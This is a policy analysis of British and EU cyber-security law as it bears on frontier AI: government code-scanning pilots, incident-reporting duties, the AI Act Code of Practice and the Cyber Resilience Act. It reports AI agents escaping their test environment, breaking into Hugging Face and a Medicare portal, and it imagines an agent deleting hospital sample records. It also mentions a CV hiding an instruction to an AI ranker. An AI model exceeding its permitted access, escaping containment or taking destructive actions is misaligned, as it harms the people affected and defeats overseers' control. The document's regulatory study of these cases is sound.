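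Models released a few months apart can differ greatly in ability. Mythos Preview came out about two months after Opus 4.6. It sometimes finished AISI's simulated attack on a company network, while Opus 4.6 completed half the steps on average.

The gap is most useful for estimating how long defenders have to patch. If it stayed at four to seven months, an open model as good as Mythos Preview would have been due between August and November 2026. One model is a weak basis for a forecast, but the estimate suggests that restricted releases give defenders months, probably less than a year.

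### Scanning the government's own code

The British government has used frontier models on its own software in two pilots. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the science department, describes the first in its case study *When AI Leaves the Lab*. The centre ran weekly hackathons for a month with nine government organisations. Teams scanned public code repositories, which attackers can also read. British policy is to publish new government code unless there is a reason not to, so officials had already reviewed this code and could send it to AI companies with little extra checking.

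The centre gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools. One team passed each repository through six AI agents in turn, each of which challenged the previous one's work. In one case an agent lowered a flaw's rating after finding that a backup mechanism was in place. A person then checked every line and confirmed whether the flaw was exposed. Another team ran conventional scanners first, then had a model investigate the results and check whether several small flaws could combine into one attack. A third department turned an earlier audit of hundreds of services into reusable instructions for Claude.

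One critical flaw was in the automation around the code for an important digital service. Anyone could post a comment on a proposed code change, and the automation would copy text from the comment into a command and run it, a mistake similar to SQL injection. An attacker could have used this to steal access tokens and possibly take over the repository. The usual protection against unknown contributors covered their code changes but not their comments.

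The teams produced 407 findings. Model use cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses, and officials found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Muncaster reports that departments patched all 407, but that claim does not appear in the case study. Other safeguards already limited the risk from some of the flaws, and departments prioritised critical and high-risk ones that an attacker could use.

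The two pilots together found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 repositories across 18 departments, according to Narayan. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) calls them "potential" vulnerabilities. The government has not published a breakdown like Anthropic's, with separate totals for suspected flaws and patches, so "addressed" could include flaws that officials judged harmless. Narayan announced an extension of the programme on 12 October. The centre had planned for the second phase to include private code, which requires more care about what an outside AI company can see.

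The case study found that how teams used a model mattered more than which model they used, because many models near the frontier were about equally good at scanning code. This helps departments with small budgets, but it also means an attacker could scan the same public code without access to a restricted model.

Scanning code does not find every kind of weakness. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff used models to look for careless settings in AISI's own cloud systems. Such settings were among the weaknesses that attackers exploited in the autumn. The time taken to fix weaknesses is a better measure of repair work than the count of flaws, and Narayan said a central monitoring service had helped to cut the time departments take to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

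### What the cyber bill would require

Unlike the pilots, which departments can choose to join, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would put legal duties on companies and other bodies that run essential services, by amending regulations from 2018. The government introduced the bill on 12 November 2025, and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. None of its duties were law at the end of November. The Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take the bill up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

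The 2018 regulations cover energy, transport, water, health, digital infrastructure and some online services. The bill adds data centres above a certain size, companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances, and large and medium managed service providers, which run IT or security for other organisations. The government included these providers because they have deep access to their customers' systems, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Regulators could also designate individual companies as critical suppliers. The bill does not cover the food industry or most of the public sector.

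An organisation covered by the bill would have to send its regulator a short notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The NCSC would receive both. Current law has only the 72-hour limit. Data centres, managed service providers and certain digital services would also have to tell customers likely to have been harmed by the incident.

The bill already covers some near misses. Operators of essential services currently have to report only incidents that disrupt the service. The bill would also cover incidents "capable of" having a significant impact, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. A water company could therefore have to report an intrusion into its control system even if staff removed the intruder before any pumps were affected.

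The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) list financial penalties under clause 21 and appeals under clause 22. As introduced, the bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for serious breaches, and £10 million or 2 percent for lesser ones. The existing maximum is £17 million, so the bill would raise the maximum fine only for companies with worldwide turnover above £425 million.

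Ministers added a stronger power in August. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes amendments that would let a senior minister order companies in the covered sectors to stop buying from a supplier, or to remove its products, on national security grounds. The public notice would name the company that received the order but not necessarily the supplier. Ministers could presumably use the power against an AI supplier, although it was modelled on the law they used to remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks.

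### What ministers said they would consider on 12 October

None of this was written specifically for AI. In his October statement, Narayan said the government was "considering" how the bill and its surrounding regime could better protect against AI cyber risks and loss of control, which the Cabinet Office describes as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. Officials would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, how to reduce AI-driven risk, and how to investigate AI incidents so that others could learn from them. The announcement did not define a serious AI incident, set a deadline or settle who would report.

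The opposition MP Ben Spencer had already raised the idea on 5 February, when he moved an amendment on incident reports, reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). The amendment would have required organisations to state whether an incident involved a kind of machine-learning failure new to their sector, even if they had prevented or reduced the damage.

The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October, a week after the announcement. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. After consultation with industry, ministers would set detailed rules in secondary legislation, which they make under powers in an act. So even if Parliament passes the amendment, companies will have to wait to learn exactly what they must do.

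Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes what appears to be the same clause as much broader. On her reading, officials could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require developers to test their models. Companies that refused would face sanctions. The two accounts are compatible, since inspecting a developer is one way to find out why its agent caused harm. But a general power to test models would give Britain the compulsory access that AISI lacks, while a power that officials could use only after an incident would be far narrower.

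Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers had asked for an emergency "kill switch". A British order could cut off British users from a model that runs on American servers but could not switch off the model.

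### An agent at a hospital's laboratory

Suppose a private laboratory analyses blood samples for several hospitals. The laboratory gives an AI agent access to its results system and tells the agent to clear a backlog. At nine on Monday morning, staff discover that the agent has deleted the links between thousands of samples and their patients. The hospitals postpone operations while the laboratory repeats the tests.

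No attacker was involved, but the bill doesn't require one. Macfarlanes' *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill progresses through Parliament* quotes a definition based on harm to the "operation or security" of computer systems. The laboratory would have to report only if a regulator had designated it a critical supplier, and its exact duties might depend on later regulations. If the normal deadlines applied, its first notice would be due by nine on Tuesday and its full report by nine on Thursday.

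| Organisation | Under the bill as drafted | What an AI-specific duty could add |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Reports if designated as a critical supplier | A statement that an agent caused the failure, with its instructions, permissions and logs |
| Hospitals | Report if the effect on systems their services rely on is serious enough | Little, since they may not know that an agent was involved |
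| IT contractor running the laboratory's systems | Reports if it is large enough and the incident affects the service it manages; tells affected customers | A record of how it monitored the agent |
| Developer of the agent | No duty merely because it made the agent | A report of its own, and a check for the same failure at other customers |

The developer's report would probably be the most useful addition. If two hundred other companies use the same agent, only the developer is likely to know who they are. The laboratory might honestly report a database failure, which would give a regulator no reason to warn the others.

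If a technician stops the agent just before it deletes anything, the "capable of" test may already require a report, provided the laboratory is a designated supplier. An AI-specific near-miss rule would matter more if it also covered the developer. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in June, weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. The escape disrupted no British essential service, and OpenAI would have had no duty to report it under the bill as drafted. The October announcement concentrates on essential services and their operators, so the new rules might not cover such an escape either.

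### Objections and the government's replies

Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the success of compulsory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how it defined "frontier" and "incidents". She also warned that a reporting deadline has little effect if nobody notices the incident. An OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, and it took months for anyone to detect and disclose this. Baker wants reporting rules to come with monitoring of what agents do while they run. Her company sells security software, but the Hugging Face case supports her argument, because OpenAI had monitoring software and did not use it on the tests that went wrong. The government has so far said that it will work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out.

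A genuine notice telling customers to change their passwords looks much like a fraudulent one. Exclaimer, an email company quoted by Business Quarter, advises providers to set up a trusted channel in advance and give customers a separate way to check a message.

Smith objects to the content of the AI clause and its timing. Ministers introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament little time to examine it. She also argues that Britain depends on foreign models and should avoid putting their developers off. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. Those delays came before the clause, so they show only that companies sometimes hold models back from Britain. A voluntary system has not guaranteed access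 either, since AISI lost it when Washington objected.

Peers complained that the bill does too little. In a report on 16 November, the Lords' National Resilience Committee called the bill's scope "limited" and urged ministers to widen it and give regulators enough resources to enforce the law. Michael Brunton-Spall, a senior official in the Government Cyber Unit, had told the committee that the public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience", yet most of that sector would have no duties under the bill. The Cabinet Office replied that it would review the report carefully (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). In October, the Lords had also outvoted the government to demand regular reviews of whether the law was fit for purpose.

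## European Union rules on AI models and on software flaws

In autumn 2026, two EU laws already covered much of what British ministers were still considering. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test and protect them and to report serious incidents. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of connected products, such as routers and office software, to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Both laws apply to foreign companies that sell in the EU.

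### The AI Act's security duties

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest model requirements for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. A developer can argue that its model should not be classified this way, and the European Commission can add models trained with less computing power.

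According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the developer has four duties. It must evaluate the model, which under the Act includes adversarial testing, also called red teaming. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the model and the physical equipment it runs on.

A separate cybersecurity duty will apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to run a power grid. These systems will have to resist outsiders who try to change their results by exploiting their weaknesses. For example, an applicant might hide an instruction in her CV telling the software to rank her first. Companies do not have to meet this duty yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The EU published the amendments on 24 July 2026, and they took effect three days later, according to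 Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

| Duty | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of new general-purpose models comply | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission can fine those developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Developers of models released before August 2025 comply | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Standalone high-risk systems comply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
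| High-risk systems built into regulated products comply | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards before the duties began. ETSI's standard on AI security was already available, but it has no formal link to the Act. The delay is understandable, but it gives sellers of CV-ranking software 16 more months before the Act requires them to defend it against hidden instructions.

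### How the Code of Practice fills in the details

The Act's duties on model developers are short and general. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) turns them into procedures. The Commission appointed Samwald, Bengio and colleagues to lead the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter.

Every company that signs this chapter must examine the risk of "cyber offence", including the risk that a model will find flaws and write exploits automatically. The company decides in advance how much risk it will accept. It then tests what the model can do in the hands of a capable attacker, and normally has independent evaluators test it too. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, points out that the company must also send the AI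 Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the launch. The company chooses its own limits, as it does under California's law, but in the EU the regulator sees the reasoning behind them.

To protect model weights, a company first states which kinds of attackers it intends to keep out, including outside criminals and its own employees. It must then keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, limit who can access them and watch for unauthorised copying. The Code exempts a model if anyone can already download a more capable one, which is sensible because a thief would gain little from the weaker model. The exemption will cover more closed models as open ones improve.

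The Code also sets deadlines for a first incident report, which usually run from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days if the model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

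The Code's category for breaches has no injury threshold, so it could cover events like the July attack on Hugging Face, which fell outside most of California's definition. OpenAI worked out its role on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, although OpenAI could have argued that most ran on an unreleased research model. The report would have come after OpenAI's public announcement, but the company would also have had to send updates to a regulator that could ask questions.

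### Who signed and what the AI Office can do

The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must demonstrate compliance in another way, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

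The Act lets developers use the Code as evidence of compliance until official European standards exist. Companies that follow those standards get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume they comply with the Act. CSET slightly overstates the benefit of signing the Code by describing it as this presumption.

The AI Office has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and have independent experts examine a model through an API or by reading its source code. If the Office finds a problem, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer can defend itself before the Commission fines it and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

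These options are milder than the sudden American shutdown of Anthropic's models in June, and Britain's AISI has no comparable legal powers. July's amendments also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission had proposed that the AI Office supervise AI systems that companies build on their own models, such as a chatbot made by the company that trained its underlying model.

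### Europe's wait for Mythos

None of these powers quickly gave Europe's defenders access to the most capable hacking model. On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA already had access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

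The talks had taken five months, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Press reports in June that ENISA already had access appear to have been premature. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised access three months before it arrived. The American ban on foreign users can explain part of that delay, but it ended on 30 June, ten weeks before the Commission's announcement. ENISA was also behind again almost immediately, because Anthropic had not opened a newer version, Mythos 5.1, to the EU.

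The AI Act would not have helped much. It lets the AI Office examine a model to check a developer's compliance or investigate a systemic risk, but it doesn't entitle ENISA to use the model to look for flaws in European software. The Act also generally covers only models that a developer supplies in the EU, so a company can avoid the Act's duties by not supplying its model there. Anthropic's first Glasswing partners were all American, which may have kept Mythos Preview outside the Act in April.

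### The duty to report exploited flaws

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network, whether or not they contain AI. It exempts some products that have their own rules, such as medical devices and cars. Most of its requirements start on 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty started on 11 September 2026. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) note in *Get Ready* that before this duty began, companies handled vulnerability disclosure mainly through voluntary sharing.

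A manufacturer must report a flaw in its product once it learns of reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation. Within 72 hours of learning of it, the manufacturer must describe in general terms the flaw and how attackers are exploiting it. It must then send a final report with a full description within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

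The manufacturer must also report severe security incidents, such as an intruder adding malicious code to its software updates. The first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour report.

Manufacturers send these reports through ENISA's Single Reporting Platform, and each report goes to ENISA and a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), normally in the country where the manufacturer makes its main decisions about product security. That team passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is sold. A manufacturer with no base in the EU reports in the country of its authorised representative or, if it has none, of its main importer, its main distributor or most of its users, in that order. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves.

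### A router flaw under both laws

Suppose a Dutch manufacturer sells a home router across Europe. On 1 March 2027, a security researcher asks an AI model to examine the router's software, and the model finds a flaw that would let anyone on the internet take control of the router. She tests the flaw on her own router and privately tells the manufacturer.

The router manufacturer doesn't have to report this flaw to the authorities, because nobody has attacked a customer, but it may do so voluntarily. The law's introductory text says that flaws found through good-faith testing should not have to be reported. The same applies to the thousands of flaws that Anthropic has sent to maintainers. If manufacturers had to report every flaw, AI tools could overwhelm the national teams with reports about harmless ones.

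At nine in the morning on Monday 10 May, the company's engineers confirm that criminals have used the flaw to break into customers' routers. The early warning is due by nine on Tuesday and the second report by nine on Thursday. The company releases a fix on 20 May, so its final report is due by 3 June. The deadlines would be the same if a person had found the flaw without AI.

The AI developer's duties depend on whether its model contributed to the harm.

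| Event | Router manufacturer | AI developer that signed the Code |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher finds the flaw with an AI model | May report voluntarily | Nothing to report |
| Criminals exploit the flaw without the model's help | Reports within 24 and 72 hours; warns users | Nothing to report |
| The developer learns that criminals used its model to write the exploit | No additional report | Reports within five days if the breach is serious, or two if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure |
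| The manufacturer releases a fix | Sends a final report within 14 days | Updates any report it has made |

The router company may never learn that the criminals used an AI model, and the developer may never learn what they did with the model's answers. The company reports to ENISA and a national team, while the developer reports to the AI Office, so the link between the model and the attack could go unnoticed unless somebody compares the two reports.

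The reporting duty covers more products than the duty to fix flaws. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to fix flaws in new products without delay, usually for at least five years. Products sold before then are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. The reporting duty already covers these older products, so the Dutch company in the example must report attacks on a router it sold in 2020, although the Cyber Resilience Act does not require it to fix that router.

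An attack by a runaway AI agent is harder to classify. OpenAI's agents used a flaw in JFrog's package store to reach the internet, with no human attacker involved. The law requires a "malicious actor" but doesn't define the term, so a manufacturer could argue that software pursuing a test score has no malice. Interpreting the term to include such attacks would be better for public safety, since other customers would face the same danger. The Commission should settle the point before a company has to decide it within 24 hours.

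### The platform's first months

The platform opened on time, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 14 September 2026). Neither ENISA nor the Commission appears to have published a count of the reports received, and the law doesn't require a running public total. ENISA's first report on trends and the Commission's review of the platform are both due by 11 September 2028, so the public may have to wait two years to find out how well reporting works.

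*Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026), an analysis in the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, describes several problems with the reporting platform at launch. Companies had to fill in forms by hand because the platform could not accept reports directly from their software. It also could not accept voluntary reports, so anyone reporting a flaw that nobody had exploited had to contact a national team or ENISA another way. If the platform went down, manufacturers were to wait until it was back up to file.

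The platform also miscalculated the deadline for the second report, setting it 48 hours after the company filed its early warning instead of 72 hours after the company learned of the attack. A company that filed its warning two hours after learning of the attack would see a due time of hour 50, which is 22 hours too early. ENISA told companies that the legal deadline still applied, and it planned to correct the counter.

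Regulators probably can't yet fine a company for failing to report, so companies have less reason to comply. The law allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the article on penalties is not among those that took effect early. On a plain reading, fines start on 11 December 2027, 15 months after the duty to report began, though no authority has confirmed this.

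Once regulators can impose fines, the main dispute is likely to be about when a company knew of an attack. Its own emails and support tickets will be the best evidence. Outsiders can also check CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, which records the date each flaw was added and had 1,695 entries on 4 September. A listing doesn't prove that the manufacturer knew of the attack, but a company that reported weeks after a flaw in its product was listed would need to explain the delay.

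### Too many reports for one attack

Companies complain that they must report the same attack several times. If criminals used the router flaw to steal the manufacturer's customer records, the company might also have to notify a data-protection authority under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A bank that was attacked would report under the EU's financial-sector rules, and an electricity company under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law for essential services. Each law has its own thresholds and forms.

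The platform solves only part of this problem. A manufacturer files once instead of writing to up to 27 national authorities, and information from the first report carries over to later ones by default, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The platform doesn't replace reports under other laws. The Commission has proposed a shared entry point for many of them in a separate bill that would also amend the GDPR and NIS2. In July 2026, that bill still had to go through the legislative process (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). Until it passes, the complaint is justified, especially for a small company whose few engineers must fill in forms while stopping an attack.

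Legislators did more to reduce duplication in the product requirements. A high-risk AI system that is also a connected product can satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity duty by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements.

### Open-source developers

Volunteers who write open-source software feared they would have the same duties as large manufacturers. The final law largely protects them. It doesn't apply to people who contribute code to projects they are not responsible for, and it generally excludes software that its makers don't earn money from. A project can accept donations or funding from companies without losing that protection, as long as it isn't trying to make a profit.

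The law places lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that support projects meant for commercial use. They must have a cybersecurity policy and report exploited flaws in software they help to develop. Regulators cannot fine them for any breach, which the EU clarified in July 2025 by correcting the original text. Micro and small manufacturers are exempt from fines only for missing the 24-hour deadline.

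It is less clear when stewards must start reporting. ENISA's guidance treats them as covered by the platform, but the article that gives them the duty isn't among those that took effect early. ENISA's page, *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, says stewards will use the platform "once applicable". On that reading, they would not have to report until December 2027.

From the same date, companies that use open-source components will have to help maintain them. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell its maintainers, deal with the flaw in its own product and share any fix it has written. This could help overloaded volunteer maintainers, but they could also get a hundred reports of one flaw if a hundred manufacturers use the same component.

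The AI Act gives open models a narrower exemption. It excuses their developers from some paperwork, but not from the duties on models with systemic risk. The American prerelease framework reportedly excludes open models.

### A store of exploited flaws

The European platform collects information about flaws that attackers are already exploiting, often before a fix exists, so it raises the same worry about theft as Gold Eagle. Keeping these flaws secret protects users less than it does with Gold Eagle because some attackers already know about them, though others may not.

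The best safeguard is that manufacturers don't have to submit the most dangerous details early. According to ENISA's list of required fields, an early warning needs little more than a title and the names of the company and product. The second report describes the flaw in general terms. Manufacturers must provide a full description only in the final report, when a fix or workaround is available. Someone who stole the reports during the first few days would therefore normally find no working exploit. However, even the name of a product under attack is useful to someone who can use an AI model to search its code.

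National teams can delay passing on a sensitive report, for instance while a company finishes a fix. In exceptional cases, even ENISA receives only a summary at first. These exceptions limit how many people could leak a flaw, but they delay warnings to countries where customers may be under attack. The law requires confidentiality, but it doesn't appear to expressly forbid a government from using a reported flaw for spying.

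ENISA tested the platform's security before launch and must notify the Commission and the national teams of any breach. AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security tools, says it also reviewed the platform's code. Company representatives log in through EU Login, the Commission's account system. Anyone who took over a representative's account might be able to read that company's reports without finding a flaw in the platform. Attackers reportedly compromised the Commission in October, but there is no public evidence that they reached EU Login or the platform.
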